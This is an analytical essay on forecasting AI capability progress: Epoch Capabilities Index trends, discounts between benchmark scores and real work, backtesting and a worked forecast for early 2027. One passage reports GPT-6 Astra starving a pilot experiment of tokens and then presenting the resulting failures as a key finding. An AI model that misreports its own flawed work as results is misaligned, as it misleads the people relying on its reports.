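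Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.4 in September 2025, a gain of 12.5 points a year. Over the same period, the record for all developers rose from Claude 3 Opus's score to GPT-5's 150.0, or 14.8 points a year, so Anthropic had fallen behind. The table compares these rates with later progress. The last column measures Anthropic's later models from GPT-5's record instead of Sonnet 4.5's score, to exclude the points Anthropic gained by catching up.

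| Later model | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio to Anthropic's old rate | Ratio without catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 23.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 19.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 23.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The scores come from different editions of the index, which can differ by about a point. Even so, the public data support METR's finding that Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and suggest that catching up accounts for more than half of the speedup. Until September, catching up could have accounted for nearly all of it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran his own check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he ended up convinced.

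Benjamin Todd raises the same problem about revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI's, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it has most of the market and can no longer take customers from rivals. Similarly, a company that has taken the ECI record can no longer gain by catching up to the leader.

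More spending could also have raised the pace. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, and that money pays for researchers, experiments, training data and larger training runs. METR's finding on training compute rules out only part of this. The explanation also overlaps with METR's own, since a company that runs far more AI agents on its research is both spending more and using more AI. Rodriguez considers a hiring spree or a new source of data a plausible trigger but a poor explanation for a year of faster progress. If spending is the main cause, the faster pace should last only while spending keeps growing quickly.

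The index mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. METR notes that scores can also understate improvement. Mathematics scores aren't rising much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades.

OpenAI's internal figure of 16.4 points a year does not suggest that the pace there has doubled. Epoch's figure for the record across all developers is 14 points a year, and its range for the pace since 2024 includes 16.4. After six months, the two rates would differ by 1.2 points, which is less than the error in one score.

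The choice between these explanations makes a fairly small difference to the forecast for a single release. An Anthropic flagship released four months after Fable 5.2 would score 4.2 points higher at the company's old rate, 5.8 higher at Ord's 1.4 times that rate, and 7.9 higher at METR's 1.9 times. The forecasts using Ord's and METR's rates differ by about two points, so the next model's score probably won't settle their disagreement.

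### Whether index points are equal steps

These slope comparisons all assume that ten points represent the same amount of progress at 160 as at 130. An index can rank every model correctly even if this isn't true, just as finishing positions in a race don't show the distances between the runners. In that case, a change of slope could be an artefact of the scale.

The ECI formula makes the problem precise. It calculates the expected score from α(C − D), the benchmark's slope times the gap between ability and difficulty. Now define a new ability U = e^C and a new difficulty V = e^D. The same formula becomes

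expected score = U^α / (U^α + V^α)

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result can show whether C or U is the right measure of ability. But if C rises in a straight line, U rises exponentially, so whether progress is steady or accelerating depends on which one you plot.

The odds of success don't depend on this choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a gain of 14 ECI points multiplies the odds by about three, whatever the starting level, and a gain of 28 multiplies them by about nine. After Epoch's 2024 break, a year of progress multiplied the odds on such a benchmark by three and a half, up from roughly two. That is a real change in predicted test results, even if nobody can say whether "intelligence" grew twice as fast.

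The scale could still be stretched in one region, for instance because the benchmarks that separate the strongest models are unusual. If so, developers should appear to speed up at the same score but on different dates. If the pace really changed, they should speed up at around the same date, whatever their scores.

The 2024 acceleration in time horizons is more convincing because the scale is known to be uneven. METR's estimates rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 to about 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so horizons should have grown unusually fast during that period. Yet they grew 40% faster afterward, when each doubling was harder to achieve.

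However, the agreement between the ECI and time horizons is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both rely heavily on tasks that a program can check, and developers trained their models on more tasks of this kind from 2024 onward. Both measures could have risen faster because training moved closer to what they test.

A forecast of the next ECI score can go wrong if a refit changes the spacing between scores. If a new edition compresses the top of the index, the apparent speed-up shrinks even though no model has changed. The forecaster should therefore calculate the old and new slopes from the same edition.

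## How far test records predict performance on real work

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores in November 2026, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tested them and four other models on Epoch's own work. Someone who had predicted the record score correctly could still have been badly wrong about how well the models would do that work. To predict performance on real work from a test score, a forecaster needs to know how much performance usually drops between the two, and a few studies have measured this drop.

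### Epoch's test on its own work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of the test, from October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They chose tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the models on the same checklist they would use for a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Epoch AI. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the checklist items on average.

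Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work. If a task has 20 checklist items and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. It would need to meet each item 97% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real items aren't independent, because a model that understands the assignment tends to get many of them right together, but complete success is still much rarer than partial success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on AA-Briefcase, a test made of multi-week office projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

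The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This work might well have passed an automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report.

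Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it is sensible for a test of remaining weaknesses, but it hides some progress. If a benchmark keeps dropping the tasks that models can do, its average can stay flat while the employer automates one task after another. A forecaster who follows such a score should count the dropped tasks as successes.

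The ECI record rose by six or seven points between the two rounds, nearly half a year of progress at the usual pace, but still no model met the standard. This evidence comes from one employer and a few tasks. An employer willing to correct drafts would get a lot of use from a model that fails Epoch's test.

*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes an older study by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety that covered a much wider range of work. It tested AI systems on real freelance projects, including product design, game development and data analysis. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result. The best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of its projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had held the ECI record that spring, came last with 0.8%. These success rates are a year out of date, but the last-place finish of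 a recent record holder suggests that ECI rank may not predict rank on real work either.

### Code that passes its tests

METR has measured the drop directly for programming. In March 2026, it asked maintainers of open-source projects about repairs that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All the repairs had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them.

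A record of 80% on this benchmark would therefore correspond to about 40% of problems solved to a maintainer's satisfaction. The true figure may be a little higher because OpenAI's audit found that the tests also reject some correct repairs. Maintainers reject some human contributions too, so halving the model's score is too large a reduction when comparing it with a person. METR adds that the agents might have done better with more elicitation or human feedback. Many agents, like human developers, can fix a rejected repair if it comes back with comments.

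In July, METR compared AI and human spending on one research task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour.

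METR then let several AI models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per attempt for computing and running costs. For each model it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model would achieve more than a person for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. At the rate METR used for human work, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%.

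This task is very easy to check because the score is a training time. The models still added little, probably because they started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can improve an already optimised result. But the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and the study covers only one task and no model newer than Opus 4.8. It also leaves out people and AI working together, which is how most researchers use these models.

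### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the largest body of data on real tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how an AI classifier reads its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. A November update under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives these success rates:

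| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that serve models to users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A forecaster who applied the 46% average to a particular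 job could be off by 20 points or more.

The September and November figures don't belong in one series. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November update covers tasks that agents completed on their own. The September chart also excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 20 sessions in 100 were uncertain and 37 of the other 80 succeeded, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

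The changing mix of tasks makes the rise hard to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and never improve at either. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate still rises from 36% to 47%, which is nearly half the size of OpenAI's reported rise for the shorter tasks. A similar shift may have contributed to that rise, since OpenAI reports notable increases in monitoring and technical help between January and August, and both have high success rates.

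The mix of tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that users of Codex, its coding agent, moved to longer and more difficult tasks as the agent improved. If researchers now hand over harder three-hour tasks than they did in March, the agents have improved more than the success rate suggests. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving each kind of work a fixed weight in the success rate, or by running the new agents on a sample of March's tasks.

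A model can also be very useful without being able to finish a task alone. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing autonomously, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasting how much a model will help therefore requires different evidence from forecasting which tasks it will complete.

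### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In November 2026, Ramez Naam used the company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that time-horizon charts badly mislead people about real work. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. He then predicted this 80% horizon from the companies' ECI scores, using the rule that five points equal one doubling of the horizon. The predictions were 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google, which implies predicted horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

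Naam already adjusted his OpenAI figure in the agents' favor, raising it from 16 minutes to allow for tasks that failed because the researcher's request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. This correction can be large, because an 80% horizon allows only 20% of tasks to fail for any reason.

OpenAI's two published bands are enough for a rough check. Taking their midpoints as 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's type of logistic curve through the success rates gives the following 80% horizons, depending on what share of the tasks nobody could have completed as set:

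| Impossible tasks | March | October | Growth in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 0.8 |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 1.2 |

The uncorrected October value matches Naam's corrected one only by coincidence. Even with 20% of tasks impossible, the October horizon is about a twelfth of the nine hours his conversion predicts, so faulty requests alone don't explain the gap.

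Much of the gap probably arises because METR counts the hours outsiders take, while OpenAI and Google count the hours of people who know the work. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as an outsider, and points out that METR and AI 2027 expected a difference of this kind. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing by that range instead leaves a factor of 1.8 to 6.6 at OpenAI.

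The choice of success rate also matters. The same curve through OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks, about one working week, is 18 times that. This is at the top of the range for contractors and maintainers, so the difference in hours could account for the entire gap at 50% success, but probably not at 80%. One possible reason is that the classifier's time estimates are rough. If some "ten-minute" tasks take an hour, agents will fail more of the apparently short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

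Naam is therefore right on the main practical point, that an index-based horizon of nine hours does not mean an agent will reliably do an employee's day of work. But the figure of "33 times" combines the difference in hours, the messiness of real requests and the error in converting from the ECI, and only some of that is a shortfall in the agents.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, as with errors in METR's human times. Real work at OpenAI would trail the index-based horizon by five doublings, or about 18 months at 110 days each. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth overcomes such differences, so his argument about the future depends on a separate claim that real horizons are growing more slowly.

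This claim matters more than the level. The horizon would take about 18 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours if it doubled every 110 days, but about three years if it doubled every 220 days.

The evidence for slower growth comes only from OpenAI, because Google published data for just one period. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict. At first sight, the rough curve seems to support his finding. Between March and October, the uncorrected 80% horizon grew by only 0.4 doublings, while the METR trend implies 1.6 to 1.9, at 131 or 110 days per doubling.

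The 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, or 1.4 doublings, which is only slightly behind the trend. If 20% of the tasks were impossible in both months, it grew by 1.8 doublings and did not fall short. The 80% horizon still falls short under that assumption, but by much less. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon more and more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

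The 80% result is also fragile because the horizon is far shorter than the tasks in the two bands used to calculate it. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the March horizon would have been 17 minutes, with no growth by October. At 14%, it would have been nine minutes and would have nearly doubled by October. Naam's estimate may be firmer, since OpenAI tracks more than two bands of task length. But four months is a short period for comparing growth rates, especially while the mix of tasks was changing.

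On this evidence, the gap at 80% success may well be growing, and the gap at 50% is growing slowly or not at all. A forecaster who needs a growth rate for real work could use the METR doubling time as the fast case and about twice that doubling time as the slow case.

### Carrying a record over to a real task

How much to discount a benchmark score depends first on how easily the benchmark task and the real task can be checked. If a program can check whether the real task is done, and the employer would accept the result, the score needs little discount for this reason. If a person has to judge the quality, METR's merge study suggests cutting the success rate by about half, and Epoch's results suggest a larger cut for open-ended work. There is no sound basis for converting benchmark scores into success rates on tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation.

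Length and context go together, so the forecaster should convert the employee's time into an outsider's before reading a success rate from the horizon.

Suppose a company wants to know how often a model will complete a certain kind of two-hour software repair without help. The model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a typical slope of 0.60. The low and high columns use METR's range for the difference in speed and a ten-point variation around one half for the share of passing work that a maintainer would accept.

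| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's time for the task | 36 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Chance of passing an automatic check | 52% | 65% | 77% |
| Share of passing work that is acceptable | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of acceptable work | 21% | 32% | 46% |

In the central case, the task is one doubling shorter than the model's horizon, so the chance of passing is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.60)), or 65%. Half of that is 32%. OpenAI's rates for serving code (25%) and research infrastructure (43%) fall within the final range, which is some reassurance, although they cover tasks of all lengths.

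The two discounts may overlap. Maintainers may have rejected some repairs because the agent didn't know the project's conventions, which is also one reason outsiders are slow. If so, the central figure is too low. But it could be too high for a company whose requests are vaguer than a benchmark's.

If the next model doubles the horizon to 80 hours, the central forecast rises only to 38%, with a range from 27% to 51%. The company would see about one more success in every 16 attempts. This assumes that the share of acceptable work stays at half. Raising that share would help the company more than doubling the horizon, but the horizon doesn't measure it.

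A company can measure its own discount instead of using these by giving the model that holds the current record 30 past tasks and grading the results as it would an employee's. If ten are acceptable, the success rate is 33%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 51%. That interval is no narrower than the calculated range, but it is based on the company's own work and standards. When the next model comes out, the company can run the same 30 tasks again to see how much of the new record carries over to its work.

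## Scoring past forecasts and setting the range of the next one

A backtest shows how large a method's errors usually are without waiting for the next model. The forecaster runs the method on old data as if the later results were unknown, then compares the forecasts with those results:

1. Pick a past date and hide everything published after it.
2. Fit the method to what remains.
3. Forecast the score for a fixed time later, such as 90 days.
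4. Reveal the result and record the error.
5. Move the date forward and repeat.

The forecaster should run two simple baselines over the same dates and use a method only if it beats both. One baseline predicts no change, and the other predicts that the record will keep improving at its average rate so far.

The table below shows how these baselines and a trend line perform on the ECI record, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and Lee's figure of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The line is refitted at each date and lowered by 1.2 points because the standing record is usually some weeks old.

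| Forecast date | Record 90 days later | No change | Last record plus average rate | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 150.3 | 150.0 | 153.7 | 152.5 |
| 5 November 2025 | 155.1 | 150.3 | 153.2 | 154.5 |
| 3 February 2026 | 161.7 | 155.1 | 158.3 | 158.2 |
| 4 May 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | 165.5 | 162.7 |
| 2 August 2026 | 166.0 | 162.5 | 165.9 | 166.3 |
| Average miss | | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

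The trend line did best, but there were only five cases. The 1.2-point correction comes from the same period as those cases, so it uses some hindsight. Without the correction, the line's average miss is 1.9 points.

The choice of dates matters even more. A forecast made on 18 August for 16 November would have been tested against Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 173.4. The trend line would have been too low by 6.4 points, the average rate by 7.6 and a forecast of no change by 10.9.

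The test also uses scores that nobody had on the forecast dates. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was 159 soon after its April release, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. A forecaster on 4 May would have started from 159, not 161.7. Epoch's July data put the record at 161.3, so a forecast of no change would have been 2.3 points too low, not the 0.8 in the table. A proper backtest needs a saved copy of the scores from each forecast date.

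### Coverage and the Brier score

Coverage is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the result. On average, nine out of ten 90% ranges should contain it. For the ECI, a forecaster can refit the trend line before each of the nine records from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5.2 and calculate a 90% prediction interval for the new score. Seven of the nine intervals contain the actual score, so coverage is 78%.

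GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, just above its upper limit of 161.66, and Fable 5.2 scored about three points above its limit. Correct 90% ranges would contain seven or fewer of nine results about 23% of the time, so these two misses are weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Both scores were above their ranges, though, which is a reason to set the next upper limit higher.

If two methods have good coverage, the one with narrower ranges is better. Coverage alone isn't enough, because a range from 0 to 1,000 would always contain the result.

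The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster averages this over all the questions, and a lower score is better.

One question to forecast is whether someone will break a new ECI record within 90 days. Of the 14 records from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra, 12 were broken within that time.

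| Probability given every time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 0.126 |
| 99% | 0.140 |

The 99% forecaster did slightly better than the 80% forecaster on the 12 records that fell quickly, but lost more on the other two, where its error of 0.99 gave a penalty of 0.98, compared with 0.64 for an error of 0.80.

When a question has several possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. One such question is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In April 2026, traders gave a 28% chance of a score from 170 to 175 and a 26% chance of a score from 175 to 180, compared with 29% and 19% in March.

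If the year ends with the record at 173.4, the March odds will score 0.61 and the April odds 0.64. Equal odds on all eight of the market's ranges would score 0.875. But if a new model or a refit lifts the record above 175, the March odds will score 0.81 and the April odds 0.68, so the traders' change in April could still turn out to be an improvement.

### Six methods and a forecast for early 2026

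Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods before using one to predict how AI agents would score in early 2026. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. The two simplest methods use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from that input.

The other four methods use an intermediate measure of general ability, either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or its "PC-1", the first principal component of benchmark scores. They first fit a straight line from date or compute to the ability measure, using only frontier models. They then fit an S-curve from ability to the benchmark score, using all models and assuming that this relationship is the same for strong and weak models.

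For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

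| Ability measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the Arena rating for their real forecast because almost every leading model had one, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. They ruled out training compute because most leading developers no longer published it.

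The backtest only modestly supports that choice. It includes few frontier models, and some of its test periods last only two months, whereas the real forecast was for almost a year ahead. The six methods also don't include a forecast of no change, so the errors don't show how much any of them improves on that simplest baseline. Some of the data also look wrong. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% and its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scores 38%, which looks more like a grading error than a real decline.

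Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Their simple harness gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens. They used METR's results for eight models on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" gives a "low-elicitation" forecast for models in a simple harness and a "high-elicitation" forecast that includes the best results on public leaderboards. Scores differ greatly between the two settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

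The highest-rated model in their data, OpenAI's o1, had an Arena rating of 1335 and scored 34% in the simple harness. A line through the record ratings in their table reaches about 1400 in January 2026. The forecast therefore extends the line beyond the latest date in the data and the S-curve beyond the highest rating. It gives these results:

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Later milestone | 95% interval for the milestone |
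|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.0 around December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the human experts. The milestones for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation. With low elicitation, the forecast reaches 90% only in January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and in June 2027 on Cybench.

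The record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, so the high-elicitation forecast of 87% was about six points too high. That is still a good forecast for a year ahead, since predicting no change from 62.2% would have been almost 19 points too low.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low because it was based mostly on models from before the reasoning era. It was too high instead, and one likely reason is that their S-curve levels off at 100%. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks, and a lower ceiling would have reduced the forecast.

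The low-elicitation forecasts apply only to a simple harness, so a company's announced score from a tuned harness can't confirm or refute them. The 66% for Cybench refers to the best public leaderboard result, and a score that allows several attempts per task wouldn't be a fair comparison.

### Which way forecasts have missed

Expert surveys have tended to be too low, the opposite of the SWE-bench forecast's error. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters. Its median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but models have reached 33%. A gap of that size corresponds to about five ECI points, or four to five months of progress, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and to about 14 ECI points, or a year, on one as shallow as WeirdML.

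In spring 2026, FRI's panel expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, or one every seven months. METR's trend since 2019 is about that fast, but its recent trend is a doubling every 131 days, which would raise the horizon from 1.5 hours to about 5.5 hours over the same period.

The panel's figure already looks too low. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and that is the usual four to six times its 80% horizon, then its 80% horizon is about seven to ten hours. This is a rough inference from a news report, and METR also changed its tasks during the year.

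Individual forecasters have made similar errors. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher published predictions about AI progress that year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". The Twitter forecast of 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was also too low.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author underestimated how much longer the 50% time horizon is on large, easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long, but now estimates around 20 times and considers more than 100 times plausible. The difference between four and 20 is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at 131 days each. A forecaster could therefore be right about METR's next figure and still be ten months behind on large, easily checked tasks.

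The same author first expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but later predicted that it would be a decent amount faster. The ECI record supports the later prediction. It rose by 12.4 points in 2025 and by about 18 points from the start of 2026 to 9 November, although the last score comes from a later edition.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. They later estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario, then raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. They were grading their own work, but the error they reported made their scenario look worse.

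| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| FRI experts, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% | 33% | Too low |
| Twitter followers, Opus 4.6 horizon | 7.9 hours | About 12 hours | Too low |
| FRI panel, best 80% horizon in 2026 | 3.4 hours | Probably 7 to 10 hours | Probably too low |
| Manifold traders in April, highest ECI in 2026 | About 174 | 173.4 so far | Close |
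| *AI 2027*, pace of progress | 100% | 65%, later 75% | Too fast |

The size and direction of the errors depend on the measure. Forecasts were too low for time horizons, which have no fixed ceiling, and for a hard test whose low scores were about to rise steeply along an S-curve. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high because scores were near a ceiling, which the method had set at 100%. The crowd's forecast was close for the ECI, where progress has been nearly linear.

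This pattern comes from only six forecasts, and they aren't independent. All of them cover 2025 and 2026, so one unexpectedly fast year could make many of them too low at once. People are also more likely to write about a forecast when the result surprises them, which may make errors look more common than they are.

It is better to correct a forecast using past errors on the same measure than to raise every forecast by a fixed amount because experts have been too cautious. If there is no record of such errors, the forecaster should widen the range instead. For time horizons and hard new tests, most of the widening should be at the upper end.

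### A forecast of the ECI record for February 2027

Suppose that on 20 November 2026 a forecaster wants to predict what the highest published ECI score will be 90 days later, on 18 February 2027. Fable 5.2 holds the current record of 173.4.

Epoch's September trend line gives about 171.8 for 18 February, which is already below the record. One simple baseline assumes no change from the last record and gives 173.4. The other adds 90 days of growth at 14 points a year to that record and gives 176.9.

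The forecast starts from Fable 5.2's estimated true level of 172.4, which is its score minus one point for luck, as in the earlier shrinkage example for GPT-6 Astra.

The forecast combines two scenarios for the pace of progress. The old-rate scenario, weighted 70%, keeps the usual 14 points a year. The faster-rate scenario, weighted 30%, doubles this to 28. METR found that the pace roughly doubled at Anthropic, but part of that was catching up, and the industry's record was still on the old trend line in September. The weighted average is about 18 points a year, slightly below the record's pace of 20 points a year since December 2025. These weights are a judgement, and another reasonable forecaster could choose 80% and 20%, or 50% each.

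If the next gaps between releases are similar to recent ones, the next Fable will arrive between mid-January and early February, and the successor to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will arrive at the end of January. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, about 10 weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. Fable 5.1 had followed Fable 5 by about 12 weeks. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

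Epoch also needs time to score a new model. It scored Fable 5 within about a week of the release, so a model probably has to come out by 11 February to count. The forecaster gives an 85% chance that at least one suitable flagship will be out and scored in time. The other 15% allows for holidays, delays and the chance that a lab shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A typical release date of 25 January would put the new flagship 77 days after Fable 5.2. Over that time, the old rate adds 3.0 points and the faster rate adds 5.9.

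| Case | Probability | Expected score of the new flagship |
|---|---|---|
| No new flagship scored in time | 15% | None |
| New flagship, old rate | 60% | 175.4 |
| New flagship, faster rate | 25% | 178.3 |

For measurement error, the forecaster allows a standard deviation of 1.5 points for Fable 5.2's true level, 1.5 for the new model's score and its ordinary variation around the trend, and 1.3 for refits of the index. The 1.3-point figure is plausible because Fable 5's published score rose by about 1.5 points between June and September. Together, these errors have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.3²), or about 2.5 points.

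If the new model scores below Fable 5.2, the existing record stands, so the forecast must take the higher of the two scores in each case rather than average the expected scores of the new models. A spreadsheet can do this by drawing a case and a set of errors thousands of times and sorting the results. Each draw must apply the refit error to both models, because a new edition of the index usually moves the top scores together.

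The central forecast is 175.7, with a 50% range from 173.9 to 177.8 and a 90% range from 172.1 to 180.8. The chance of a new record is about 74%. The 90% range extends below 173.4 only because a refit could lower Fable 5.2's score.

As a rough check, 12 of the last 14 records were beaten within 90 days, or 86%. A lower chance makes sense this time because Fable 5.2 set an unusually high record, and the record o1 set with a six-point jump in 2024 lasted 104 days. In the 90 days after each of the 13 records from o1-mini to Fable 5, the record rose by a median of 2.9 points and never by more than 5.5. After GPT-6 Astra, it rose by 7.4 points in just over two months. The forecast has a median rise of 2.3 points, and the top of its 90% range is also 7.4 points above the current record.

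The central forecast isn't very sensitive to the disputed weights. Giving the two rates equal weight raises it by half a point, to 176.2, and moves the top of the 90% range to 181.4. Lowering the chance of a scored flagship from 85% to 70% has a slightly larger effect, reducing the central forecast to 175.0. News about release dates can therefore change a 90-day forecast as much as evidence about the pace of research.

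The next Fable's score would be the most useful new evidence about the pace. If the model comes out around 25 January, the forecaster can compare how likely its score was under each rate, using the expected scores of 175.4 and 178.3 and the standard deviation of 2.5. The 30% weight on the faster rate then changes as follows:

| Score of the next Fable | New weight on the faster rate |
|---|---|
| 173 | 7% |
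| 175 | 15% |
| 177 | 31% |
| 179 | 54% |
| 181 | 75% |

The forecaster should choose the model for this test in advance. Waiting for several January releases and using the highest score would make the faster rate look more likely than it is. If the chosen model is released earlier or later than expected, the forecaster should recalculate both expected scores for the actual release date.

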